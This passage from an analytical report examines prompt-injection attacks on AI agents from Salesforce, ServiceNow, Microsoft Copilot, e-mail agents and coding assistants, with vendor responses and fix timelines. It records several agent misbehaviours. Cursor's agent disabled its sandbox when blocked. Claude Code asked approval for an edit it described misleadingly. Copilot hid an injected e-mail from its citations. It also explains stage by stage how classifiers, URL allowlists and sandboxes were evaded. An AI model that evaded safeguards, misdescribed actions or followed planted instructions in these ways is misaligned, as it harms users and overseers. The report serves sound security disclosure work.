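Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, called Noma's finding a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug". The Trusted URLs rule restricts outside communication only when it goes through web addresses, but an Agentforce agent can also send e-mail.

Less than seven months after ForcedLeak became public, another security company, Capsule Security, planted instructions in a public lead form that made an agent send back lead data by e-mail (Security Boulevard, *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*, 2026). Capsule named this flaw PipeLeak. The attacker again needed no login, and Capsule found no cap on the amount of data the agent would send, according to Claw Times. A list of trusted web addresses did not stop the leak because the agent was using a tool that the customer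 had given it for legitimate correspondence.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could already switch on human confirmation. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is not really an agent. He has a point, because employees who approve dozens of routine messages a day will stop reading them. But a company could require approval only for messages that go to new recipients or contain records from other customers. Salesforce's answer was weak because the protection was optional, which left customers exposed if they had changed nothing. Eight months earlier, Salesforce had already decided that password resets were too risky to leave to the customer's settings.

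Claw Times reports that, after press coverage, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for e-mail actions. When the flaw was first disclosed, Salesforce had not assigned it a CVE or published an advisory. Microsoft did assign a CVE to a similar form-based flaw that Capsule had found in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. A security team that relies on CVE lists would therefore have learned of Microsoft's flaw but could have missed Salesforce's.

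That omission matters even though Salesforce runs the service and customers have no patch to install, because planted text stays in the database after a fix. After ForcedLeak, Noma had advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, which they can do only if they know there is something to look for.

### Now Assist: agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests as tickets. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes ready-made agents, each with a limited job. A feature called agent discovery lets them cooperate. If one agent cannot finish a task, the component that manages the work calls a second component, the Orchestrator, to search for a more suitable agent on the same team.

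Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what this meant for an employee with few rights. He created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. In the description of a new ticket, he put an instruction to fetch the contents of a restricted ticket, with a suggestion to find other agents if necessary. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, but Now Assist brought in a record-management agent, which copied the restricted text into the new ticket, where the attacker could read it.

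No data left the platform, so a rule like Trusted URLs would not have stopped this attack. The attack got past the access checks because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. In other tests, Costello made an agent give the attacker's account the administrator role and, where the system allowed it, send the contents of records out by e-mail. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

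Three default settings made agent discovery possible. Both LLMs that customers could select supported it, agents published to the same chat channel automatically became a team, and each new agent was discoverable by the others. Costello writes that administrators often did not realise their agents had been grouped.

Costello contacted ServiceNow, which confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. AppOmni's account gives no severity score and no dates for this exchange, and places the discovery only "earlier this year". The findings became public in November 2025. Costello accepted that the behaviour was intended, but told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options.

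AppOmni's report calls the problem a misconfiguration, which is an odd name for settings that ServiceNow chose. But not all the defaults were careless. Costello found that the attacks succeed only if the agents' tools can act without a person's approval, and a system-wide setting that makes all of an agent's tools act this way was off by default. The report does not say whether the two ready-made agents in his main test came with approval turned off. It therefore shows that ServiceNow's defaults let agents find and use one another, but not that every customer who kept the defaults was vulnerable to the full attack.

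Costello advises customers to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends e-mail, and to put agents into small teams, each with one task. He concedes that separating the teams does not stop an injection, but it limits the injection to actions that agents in the affected team can perform.

His advice is sensible, but it requires administrators to keep track of how agents combine. Suppose an administrator publishes an agent that only summarises tickets. A year later, a colleague adds a record-editing agent to the same channel, and the old agent can now cause changes that its publisher never considered. Neither has made an obvious mistake, and documentation helps only if the colleague reads it with the old agent in mind. On 19 November 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to address this problem, AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow agents and blocks injections.

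### Which fixes removed a capability

The changes after these reports differ in how much they took away from an attacker.

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slack's patch, August 2024 | The reported scenario, according to Slack | Unclear, because Slack's statement did not describe the mechanism |
| Salesforce's recovery of the expired domain, 2025 | Leaks to that domain | Leaks to any other listed domain where an attacker can receive data |
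| Salesforce's Trusted URLs, September 2025 | Leaks to web addresses outside the customer's list | E-mail and other tools |
| Salesforce's confirmations, August 2025 and April 2026 | Unattended use of the covered actions | Custom actions without confirmation, and approvals given without reading |
| ServiceNow's new documentation, 2025 | Nothing by itself | The whole attack, where agents share a team and act without approval |

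Recovering the domain closed only one path. Trusted URLs went further by stopping agents from contacting arbitrary servers, an ability few customers would miss. Mandatory confirmation for e-mail is a greater loss to customers, because unattended correspondence is one of the things companies buy agents for. Salesforce made that change only after Capsule had demonstrated the leak. If Salesforce had responded to ForcedLeak by listing every way an agent can send data out, e-mail would have been an obvious entry, because the employee's request in Noma's test already asked the agent to draft an e-mail.

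None of the three vendors stopped its assistant from processing text by outsiders or less privileged users alongside private data. Doing so would have been the most thorough way to prevent these attacks, but a sales agent that cannot read new leads is of little use. Slack came closest to offering this separation as an option, since owners and administrators could restrict the use of files in answers.

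Salesforce has acted more drastically in another case. On 27 August 2025, two days after it announced the second set of confirmations, it disconnected Drift, an app made by Salesloft, because of a security incident. The next day, it disabled all integrations with Salesloft's products until further notice. The advisories do not attribute that incident to prompt injection. The cases also differ because Drift was another company's product and had been involved in an actual incident, while Noma had demonstrated what an attacker could do. Agentforce stayed on while Salesforce prepared its fix. For the six weeks between Noma's report and the Trusted URLs rule, customers who used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead had no public warning that would have let them decide whether to switch it off themselves.

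## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated fixes, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft sells to companies for use with Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the material she has permission to open, including her mailbox, shared files and Teams chats. It puts the passages that look relevant into the prompt of an LLM, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's e-mail address can add to the material it searches by sending her a message.

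Between January 2025 and August 2026, security researchers reported at least seven ways to abuse this arrangement, and Microsoft closed six of them. Because all seven concern the same product, readers can check which weaknesses remained after each fix for later researchers to find.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found that an e-mail could make Copilot send out company data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that June that Aim had told Microsoft and had not made the flaw public until it was fixed. The flaw, named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), is a real case of the inbox example given at the start. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account of how the attack worked.

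The attacker's e-mail first had to get into the prompt, and Copilot only retrieves passages that seem related to the employee's question. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and pick the points nearest to the question. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, so the researchers assumed it works this way. A short e-mail is one point, and few questions will land near it, but the software splits a long e-mail into pieces, each with its own point. The researchers therefore wrote a long e-mail whose parts covered different everyday office subjects and repeated the instruction in each part. Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics.

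The attack next had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, which are intended to stop indirect prompt injections (Microsoft calls them XPIA, short for cross-prompt injection attacks) before they reach the LLM. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were for the e-mail's recipient and never mentioned an AI. Office mail is full of requests, so there was little for a classifier to detect. Ravia adds that training a better one would take a large collection of real injections, and good collections are scarce.

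The third stage was choosing what to steal. The attacker did not need to know what the company's files contained, because the e-mail told the LLM to pick out the most sensitive item in its context. That item could be a retrieved file, an earlier part of the conversation, or the names that Copilot loads by default. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the LLM to data from inside it. He compares the LLM to a program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it, which is Hardy's confused deputy.

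Finally, the attack had to send the data out. Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The same gap let through images, which a browser loads without a click. A Content Security Policy, the kind of rule that failed at Salesforce, allowed the browser to load images only from listed addresses, most of which belonged to Microsoft. One listed address led to a Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The browser sent the data to Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed it on to the attacker. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint and required the victim to accept an invitation. The Teams version did not require this.

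The e-mail also asked its reader not to refer to it, and Copilot duly left it out of the sources it cited.

The "zero-click" attack didn't require the victim to open the e-mail, but she did have to ask Copilot a question that brought it up. Ravia gives no figure for how often that happened or how often the whole chain worked. Willison found EchoLeak less novel than the press did, describing it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both views are defensible, since image leaks were old by 2025 but many of the earlier ones required the user to point the assistant at the attacker's material.

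Ravia writes that, as far as he knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. This is probably a little too strong, since a rule that keeps Copilot away from labelled files should have kept those files out of its context. The rule would not have protected the rest of the mailbox.

### Trusted addresses that fetch other addresses

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. About a year later, the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot by a similar route, which *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes. The attacker sent the victim a link to Microsoft's own Copilot search page. The link contained search text, which Copilot treated as instructions. After one click, Copilot looked through the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

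To guard against this, Copilot converted any formatting code in an answer to plain text, so that the browser would have no image to load. But the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and the conversion ran only after the answer was complete, so the browser had already sent the image request. The policy on image addresses still applied, but it allowed Bing. Bing's image search fetches whatever picture address a user gives it, so a Microsoft server again delivered the data.

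The use of Bing is hard to excuse. Ravia's account of EchoLeak had included the list of permitted image addresses, including Bing's, and had explained that a listed service which fetches other addresses defeats the list. Microsoft could have checked which other services on the list did the same. Taler recommended this kind of review in June 2026. Microsoft had also relied on Bing addresses in its 2023 repair to Bing Chat, which allowed images from only a few of them.

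On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) published three more zero-click chains in *ReLeak*, all starting with an e-mail. In one of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing sent the information to the attacker's server by fetching that address. The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes, at least seven weeks after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak. This does not prove that the first repair failed, because SearchLeak and the new attack may have used different Bing functions, but data could still get out through Bing after Microsoft had learned of one way this could happen.

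### Code and generated files

LLMs are bad at arithmetic, so Copilot can also write small programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows how hidden text in a document made Copilot use this feature against the user. Lahav works for Rubrik, a data security company.

Copilot had a safety layer that refused to run code for inspecting the sandbox. The layer responded to the code's apparent purpose, so Lahav's team got past it by disguising the code as a harmless task. Occasionally, Copilot examined the disguised code first and declined to run it. The researchers then escaped the sandbox through a conventional flaw in the Azure software that runs such isolated environments.

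The attacker could type a request to the victim's Copilot, read the whole answer and decide what to ask next, which made the attack worse than a single leak. In a demonstration of about 35 seconds, the attacker asked for every document containing passwords and for summaries of private meetings, while the victim saw only an innocent reply about the document she had uploaded. These details come from a Tokyo press briefing covered in HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. At the briefing, Lahav explained that the sandbox could not connect to the internet but the machine underneath it could. He thought the environment had exposed far more than Copilot needed.

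Microsoft finished its repair in April 2026, two months after Rubrik's report, and paid a $48,000 reward. But in one of the ReLeak chains, reported that summer, code running in the sandbox again sent data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

In the last ReLeak chain, Copilot created a file containing an address that included the stolen data. Microsoft's background systems requested that address when they processed the saved file, which could happen after the conversation had ended. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The chain does not need the sandbox, and a list of permitted image addresses does not stop it, because the victim's browser makes no request.

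Lahav said at the briefing that the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are what make an assistant useful, and that all three keep growing. Copilot's code and file features support his point. Customers want both features, but each gave attackers a way to get data out that was unrelated to the route Microsoft closed in EchoLeak.

### The Word document that copies its instructions

Håkon Måløy found an attack in which no data leaves the company, and describes it in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) on En Klype Salt, his Norwegian blog on machine learning and statistics. If an employee downloads a market analysis that contains hidden instructions and gives it to Copilot in Word as a source for a financial report, Copilot changes the company's own figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, the same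 thing happens again, even without the original document.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed an injection spreading from one assistant to the next, but only in a mock application. Måløy believes he is among the first to publicly demonstrate this kind of spread through documents in a mainstream office product. His injection also travels between colleagues, who have good reason to trust each other's reports.

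Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact text he had used. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first mitigation, released on 3 April, was a new way of editing with Copilot. On 9 April, Måløy verified that it stopped his original wording, but he got the attack to work again the same day by giving the planted text a different task. The second mitigation, on 14 July, was a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, he reproduced the attack on the even newer GPT-5.6.

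The two sides had agreed to wait 90 days before publication and extended this twice, to 144 days. Måløy then published while the attack still worked, describing the mechanism but withholding the text. He argued that companies cannot reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about. That seems right, since there was no fix to wait for.

He advises customers to treat documents from outside as untrusted, review them before giving them to Copilot, and check what Copilot produces. He says this does not fully solve the problem. An employee reading a document normally will not see hidden text, and the only sure way to catch an altered figure is to compare it with the original, which is much of the work Copilot was supposed to save.

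This is the most informative of the seven findings. In the other six, Microsoft could block a route by which data left the system. Here there was no such route to block, so the fix had to stop the LLM from following the planted text, and two attempts failed to do that reliably. Måløy does not report how often his attack succeeded before and after each change, so the newer models may well resist it more often than the older ones did.

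### The seven findings compared

| Finding and publication date | Entry point | Exit route | What the user has to do | CVSS score | Time from report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, June 2025 | E-mail from anyone | Image address, by way of Teams | Ask Copilot a related question | 9.3 | About 4 months (January to May 2025) | None, according to Microsoft |
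| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, 15 June 2026 | Link to Microsoft's search page | Image address, by way of Bing | Click the link | 6.5 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (US database) | Fixed in early June 2026; Varonis gives no report date | None reported |
| Word finding, 28 July 2026 | Document from outside | None; it alters and infects new documents | Use the document as a source | No score known | Unfixed after 144 days | None reported |
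| ChatMate, CVE-2026-32193, 6 August 2026 | Document from outside | Code that escapes the sandbox | Upload the document to Copilot | 8.8 | About 2 months (February to April 2026) | None reported |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115, 3 December 2026 | E-mail from anyone | Image address, by way of Bing | Make a normal request that involves the e-mail | Record not yet public | 87 to 109 days | None known to the researchers |
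| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132, 3 December 2026 | E-mail from anyone | Generated file, by way of background systems | As above | Record not yet public | 83 to 105 days | None known to the researchers |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501, 3 December 2026 | E-mail from anyone | Code in the sandbox | As above | 8.6 | 28 to 50 days | None known to the researchers |

The ranges for ReLeak are based on the period when the researchers sent their reports and the date of each patch, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as 15 November, 11 November and 17 September. The magazine's description of Microsoft's reaction as prompt fits the sandbox flaw, but the other two repairs took about three months or more, only slightly less than the EchoLeak fix.

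The scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worst. Taler reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest severity label, "critical", but a medium numerical score of 6.5. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it assumed that the victim did not have to do anything, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. That assumption is enough to explain the gap. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that lets an outsider without an account read data over the network, but not change it, scores 7.5 with no user interaction and 6.5 with it. Microsoft's score is the more accurate one, since the attack did need a click. But the formula does not account for what is in the mailbox, and Varonis extracted, among other things, a security code for logging in to another service.

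Sources also differ on when Microsoft fixed SearchLeak. Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk* gives 4 June, and a press article reposted by SoylentNews implies 9 June.

### Flaws in the consumer Copilot

Microsoft also offers a Copilot for private users. Flaws in that product do not belong in the table because they expose one person's data rather than a company's files, but one of them is relevant to SearchLeak.

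Varonis had earlier found an attack on the consumer product, which it called Reprompt. It too began with one click on a link that contained instructions. Copilot then leaked data little by little, and the attacker's server used each answer to produce the next instruction, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's copy of the report. When Varonis tried the same kind of link on the business product, it also worked. Taler writes that this surprised the team, because business customers were supposed to have additional guardrails. Microsoft had evidently not removed this entry point from every product that had it.

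CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) became public in August 2026. According to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026), it had a score of 8.8 and combined a prompt that ran automatically, data theft, and planted text that stayed in Copilot's memory.

### Microsoft's layers, and what it counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences against prompt injection describes several layers, so that an attack that gets past one should run into another. Besides the guardrails, file labels and user approvals covered in the opening section, these include ordinary code that blocks known ways of sending data out. According to the article that SoylentNews reposted, Copilot cannot submit web forms or send e-mails by itself, which is why attackers turned to images.

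Layering security measures is sensible when each one sometimes fails. If four independent layers each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. But this calculation assumes random attacks, and researchers and criminals choose theirs deliberately. The researchers who found EchoLeak worked on one obstacle at a time until they could get past the classifier, the link filter, the list of image addresses and the citations. Their chance of getting through was then no longer the product of four small probabilities. The layers did make the attack laborious. Finding the SharePoint address took what Ravia called "tedious digging", and the team then had to search further for the Teams one. But only the first people to find the chain have to do this work, because others can copy it.

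Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, so a report showing only that a hidden sentence slanted a summary might not qualify. Måløy's finding was borderline because no data left the company. Microsoft still confirmed the behaviour and opened a case for each of his two reports, apparently in part because the injection had falsified figures in a financial report.

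The criterion also affects what "fixed" means. ChatMate's CVE number refers to the flaw in the Azure software, which has little to do with language models. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Microsoft published three more Copilot flaws that could disclose information, all already repaired in its cloud. Microsoft classifies one of them as a failure to clean up output before another component uses it, and tells customers that it is "fully mitigated". That can be entirely true of the component, but the LLM may still follow the next planted instruction, and that weakness has no CVE number.

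Publishing these records at all is an improvement on what Salesforce did after PipeLeak. But when the ReLeak report came out, weeks after the patches, two of its three CVE numbers were still only reserved, so customers had to rely on the researchers' description.

### Has there been too little progress?

Cato AI Labs found both EchoLeak and ReLeak, so it is well placed to compare 2025 with 2026. It was called Aim Labs before Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the lab's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

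They also have something to sell. Cato offers security products for companies that use AI, and Ravia's report on EchoLeak ended by recommending a guardrail that Aim had developed, although the same report described how his team got past Microsoft's guardrails. Varonis and Rubrik are security companies too, and all of them benefit if customers decide that Microsoft's protection is not enough.

Still, the evidence supports them on whether an e-mail can steer Copilot. EchoLeak got past the classifier in early 2025 because its instructions read like ordinary requests to a colleague. According to Punto Informatico, in the summer of 2026 Copilot did not follow blunt commands but did follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests, which is much the same weakness. Måløy, who thanks Microsoft's staff for working with him, concludes from his own tests that no robust mitigation exists for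 this class of attack.

Microsoft's record looks better when judged by what happened to customers. It centrally repaired all six of the flaws that let data out, so no company was left running an old version. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* notes, for example, that users did not have to do anything. With conventional office software, some customers would still have been exposed years later. Nobody has reported a theft through any of the seven attacks.

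Victims would have seen little or nothing, so the value of a statement that no customers were affected depends on whether the company making it could have detected a theft. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. This deserves some weight, because the stolen data would have passed through a Teams server that Microsoft runs, and Microsoft could search for suspicious requests. For ReLeak, Cato says only that it is not aware of any affected customers. This is much weaker evidence, because Cato does not run Bing or Microsoft's background systems.

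The number of disclosures also does not show whether Copilot has become safer. Cato's researchers found ReLeak by having AI agents write and test malicious prompts, and a team that can try far more attacks will find more flaws even in a product that has become safer. A better measure would be how much work each successful attack took in 2025 and in 2026, or how often the same set of attacks succeeded against each version of Copilot.

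The strongest criticism of Microsoft is that it closes exits for stolen data one at a time. That would eventually be enough if the number of exits stayed the same, but Copilot also runs code and generates files, and in 2026 researchers found exits in both. The Bing exit is less forgivable because it was old and a published list had already named it. The researchers' judgement is therefore fair about the weakness they exploited and about Bing. It is too harsh if it means that Microsoft's customers were no better protected in December 2026 than before EchoLeak, since each repair stopped at least one working method of theft.

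Customers also had to wait for each repair. Ravia considered it very likely that any organisation with Copilot had been at risk until the EchoLeak fix, and the ReLeak image route stayed open for at least 87 days after the researchers reported it. Microsoft was more cautious with its agent features for Windows, which it shipped switched off. A comparable precaution for Copilot would be to exclude external e-mail from its searches. That would have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains at the first stage, whichever routes were open for sending data out. It would not have stopped SearchLeak or the two attacks that used documents, and employees could no longer ask Copilot about e-mails from customers.

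## E-mail agents and coding assistants: reports declined or left unfixed

Microsoft confirmed all seven Copilot findings and fixed six. Researchers who report prompt injection to other vendors often either get no answer or learn that the vendor does not consider the attack a flaw in its product.

E-mail agents, which let an LLM search, write, send and delete a user's mail, provide an unusually large sample of such replies. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, and found 104 candidate applications. They attacked the 63 that connected an LLM to a working mail service and could complete a task with a test mailbox, then contacted the makers. The current version of the study also covers ten mail providers, four frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and six LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet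 4.6.

The researchers checked each application's public presence and release history so that the sample would not consist mainly of demos. Still, they could swap the LLM behind every application, which customers of closed business products usually can't do, so the results may not carry over to products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### A false report about the mailbox

The attacker in this study knows the victim's e-mail address and can only send her e-mail. Older attacks of this type plant a command that has little to do with her request, such as forwarding private mail when she asked for a summary. Current models usually ignore such commands, and four standard versions of these attacks succeeded in only 5 to 8% of attempts.

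Wu and colleagues instead made the attacker's e-mail look like a technical notice about the mailbox, such as a storage error. The notice presents the action the attacker wants as a repair the agent must make before it can continue. That action then appears to be a step in the user's task, so the LLM has no conflict to resolve. An e-mail agent also can't ignore all such notices, since mailboxes do fill up and messages do bounce.

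In the main experiment, the attacker had four possible goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing messages, giving the user a false answer, and tampering with the mailbox. For each goal and each of the six LLMs, the researchers tried five attack e-mails on each of the four frameworks, for a total of 480 attempts. Of these, 353 (73.5%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 57.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The best competing method, in which an LLM repeatedly refines the attack text, reached 33%.

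The attack's success depended mostly on the false error. When the researchers removed the error and kept the rest of the message, the success rate fell to 23%. When they kept the error but removed the explanation connecting it to the attacker's action, the rate was 40%.

Common defences barely helped. Microsoft's Spotlighting lowered the rate from 73.5% to 72.9%, and LLM-based detectors left it at about 70%. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged between 5% and 9% of the attack e-mails. Limiting which tools the agent could use for a given task brought the rate down to 27%.

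The researchers also built a defence, which stopped all 480 attempts. It queries the mail provider to check whether the claimed error exists, then checks whether the proposed action and recipient fit the user's request. The first check works even if the LLM treats the notice as real, because the provider's records don't depend on the contents of an e-mail. But the researchers designed this defence against their own attack. An attacker who used a pretext unrelated to the state of the mailbox would face only the second check.

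On the 63 real applications, Wu and colleagues tested only mail theft, using invented messages and accounts they controlled. They ran every application with each of the six LLMs on Gmail, and then with GPT-5.2 on every mail provider it supported. In each test they kept trying until an attack worked, and one always did, after fewer than two attempts on average. The total of 870 tests appears to count the 63 runs with GPT-5.2 on Gmail twice, which would leave 807 different combinations.

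A result of 100% after repeated attempts is not comparable with 73.5% for single attempts, but it is probably more relevant to a business because an attacker can try again.

### What an unanswered report can show

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but the acknowledged flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published.

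For that reason, they withheld the names of the vendors and the CVE numbers. This protects users from attackers who would look for unpatched products, but it also means users can't find out whether their own agent is affected.

The other 45 application makers had not acknowledged their reports. According to Wu and colleagues, the remaining reports are under review or being fixed. That may be true of some, but a vendor that has not replied could also have overlooked the message, abandoned the project or decided that the report was wrong, and the sender cannot tell which.

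A vendor that does not reply to a report may still fix the flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, never replied to researchers who reported a flaw in September 2026, but it released a patch three weeks later, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. The 45 missing acknowledgements should therefore not all be read as refusals, but they left the researchers unable to tell users of those products whether a fix was coming. The researchers also had to decide without the vendors' help when publishing would do more good than harm.

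An open refusal is easier to interpret, but users may learn no more from it. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, omits the names of the products the company attacked because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

A vendor's size probably affects how it responds to reports. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six large commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. More than 80% revealed their system prompts to someone who asked in the right way. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem's severity, both as medium. The comparison with e-mail agents is loose, because these attackers typed directly into the application and did not take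 over anyone else's mailbox. But a large platform is more likely than the maker of a small e-mail agent to have staff who read security reports.

### Five browsers inside coding assistants

The vendors of coding assistants are mostly large companies, and their replies varied too. A coding assistant reads a developer's project and can run commands on her computer, which often holds credentials for her employer's servers. Several of these products now include a browser so the agent can preview the page it is building or read a website.

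An ordinary browser treats every page as possibly hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a file opened from the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what appears in the address bar. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that sells protection for coding agents, showed that at least one of these rules failed in each of five products.

In Claude Desktop, VS Code and Codex, a file in a project could read the rest of the disk. Forever's example was a project that looked like a dull financial report. A developer asks the assistant to set it up by following its README, a text file of instructions. The assistant shows her a link to a page in the project, and she clicks it. Nothing seems to happen, but the page collects passwords and access keys from other folders and sends them out. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted such pages to the project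 folder, but the restriction did not cover a background script started by the page. Codex had no restriction.

Cursor's flaw was closer to a classic prompt injection. A web page showed a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked for permission to run the command, and the developer could approve by pressing a single key. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Forever says this attack does not work every time. In GitHub Copilot, a page could put a false address in the address bar above a fake login form.

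Help Net Security gives the following dates and replies, all from 2026.

| Product and vendor | Forever's report | Vendor's reply | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Anthropic | 23 July | Declined because of the trust prompt; Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed on 24 July | Apparently fixed by 29 October; date not given |
| VS Code, Microsoft | Date not given | Declined because of the trust prompt | None by 29 October |
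| Codex, OpenAI | 27 July | None | None by 29 October |
| Cursor | 10 September | None | 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot, GitHub (owned by Microsoft) | None before the fix | Not applicable | 13 October |

Vendors' replies do not predict very well whether they fixed the flaws. Cursor fixed its product without replying, while Microsoft replied but left VS Code unchanged. The entry for Claude Desktop is inferred from Help Net Security's report, which counts only the flaws in Codex and VS Code as still open.

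### What a developer agrees to when she trusts a folder

Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks a developer whether she trusts a project's folder when she opens it. If she agrees, the vendors consider harm from its contents to be outside what they promise to prevent.

There is a good argument for this position. Installing a software project's components or running its tests can execute code that its author chose, with the developer's own permissions. If she trusts a malicious project, its author may already have an easier way to steal her keys than a trick with a preview page, and a vendor would struggle to keep a promise to protect her. Vendors also need some boundary, or every harmful program that a user decides to run would count as a flaw in the tool that ran it.

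Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes an AI tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt provides "zero protection to the user". He gives no figures, and some developers surely do refuse. But developers have to decide before they have had a chance to look at the project, and they would like to use the assistant to look at it. Their agreement is weak evidence that they have judged the project to be safe.

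The vendors' own design also counts against them, because Anthropic and Microsoft had written code to keep a local page inside the project folder. This suggests that they did not think trust in a project should extend to the whole disk. They could reply that the code was an extra precaution they never promised would hold, and that a flaw in it is an ordinary bug. That distinction is fair when deciding whether to pay a reward or assign a CVE, but it does not justify leaving the flaw unfixed, and Microsoft had not fixed it by the end of October.

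Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed one day after Forever's, which makes Anthropic's boundary harder to understand. The two companies may have found different flaws, or Noma may have demonstrated a consequence that Forever had not. If the reports were equivalent, Anthropic applied its rule inconsistently. In any of these cases, a researcher could not have known in advance which kind of report Anthropic would accept.

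### Approving an action that the prompt misdescribes

A similar disagreement arose in July 2026 over a flaw that the security company Wiz named GhostApproval. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes how the flaw affected six coding assistants. A malicious project contained a symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file. The assistant asked permission to edit what looked like a harmless settings file in the project, but the change went to the file behind the link. An attacker could use this to gain lasting access to the developer's machine.

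Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw as high or critical and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. The approval is a weaker reason than it sounds, because the user in Wiz's test approved a different action from the one Claude Code carried out. Claude Code had recognised in its reasoning that the file was a link to its own settings, but when it asked for approval it mentioned only the project's settings file.

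Anthropic changed the product anyway. It added a warning at about the time Wiz presented its findings, and current versions of Claude Code work out where a link leads. This shows that a rejected report can still lead to a useful repair. But as with Salesforce's PipeLeak, customers who watch for official security notices could have missed it.

Approval was even less meaningful in Windsurf, another of the six products, which wrote the change to disk before showing the buttons to accept or reject it. A user who clicked "reject" was undoing a change that had already been made. Human approval, a common proposal for limiting agents, can protect users only if the approval prompt describes the real action and appears before the agent acts.

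### A file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for instruction files that developers leave in their projects. Codex looks for one named AGENTS.md and follows it only in a folder it trusts, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there with Codex. After that, a website can save a new instruction file to the folder without asking, and Codex will follow it.

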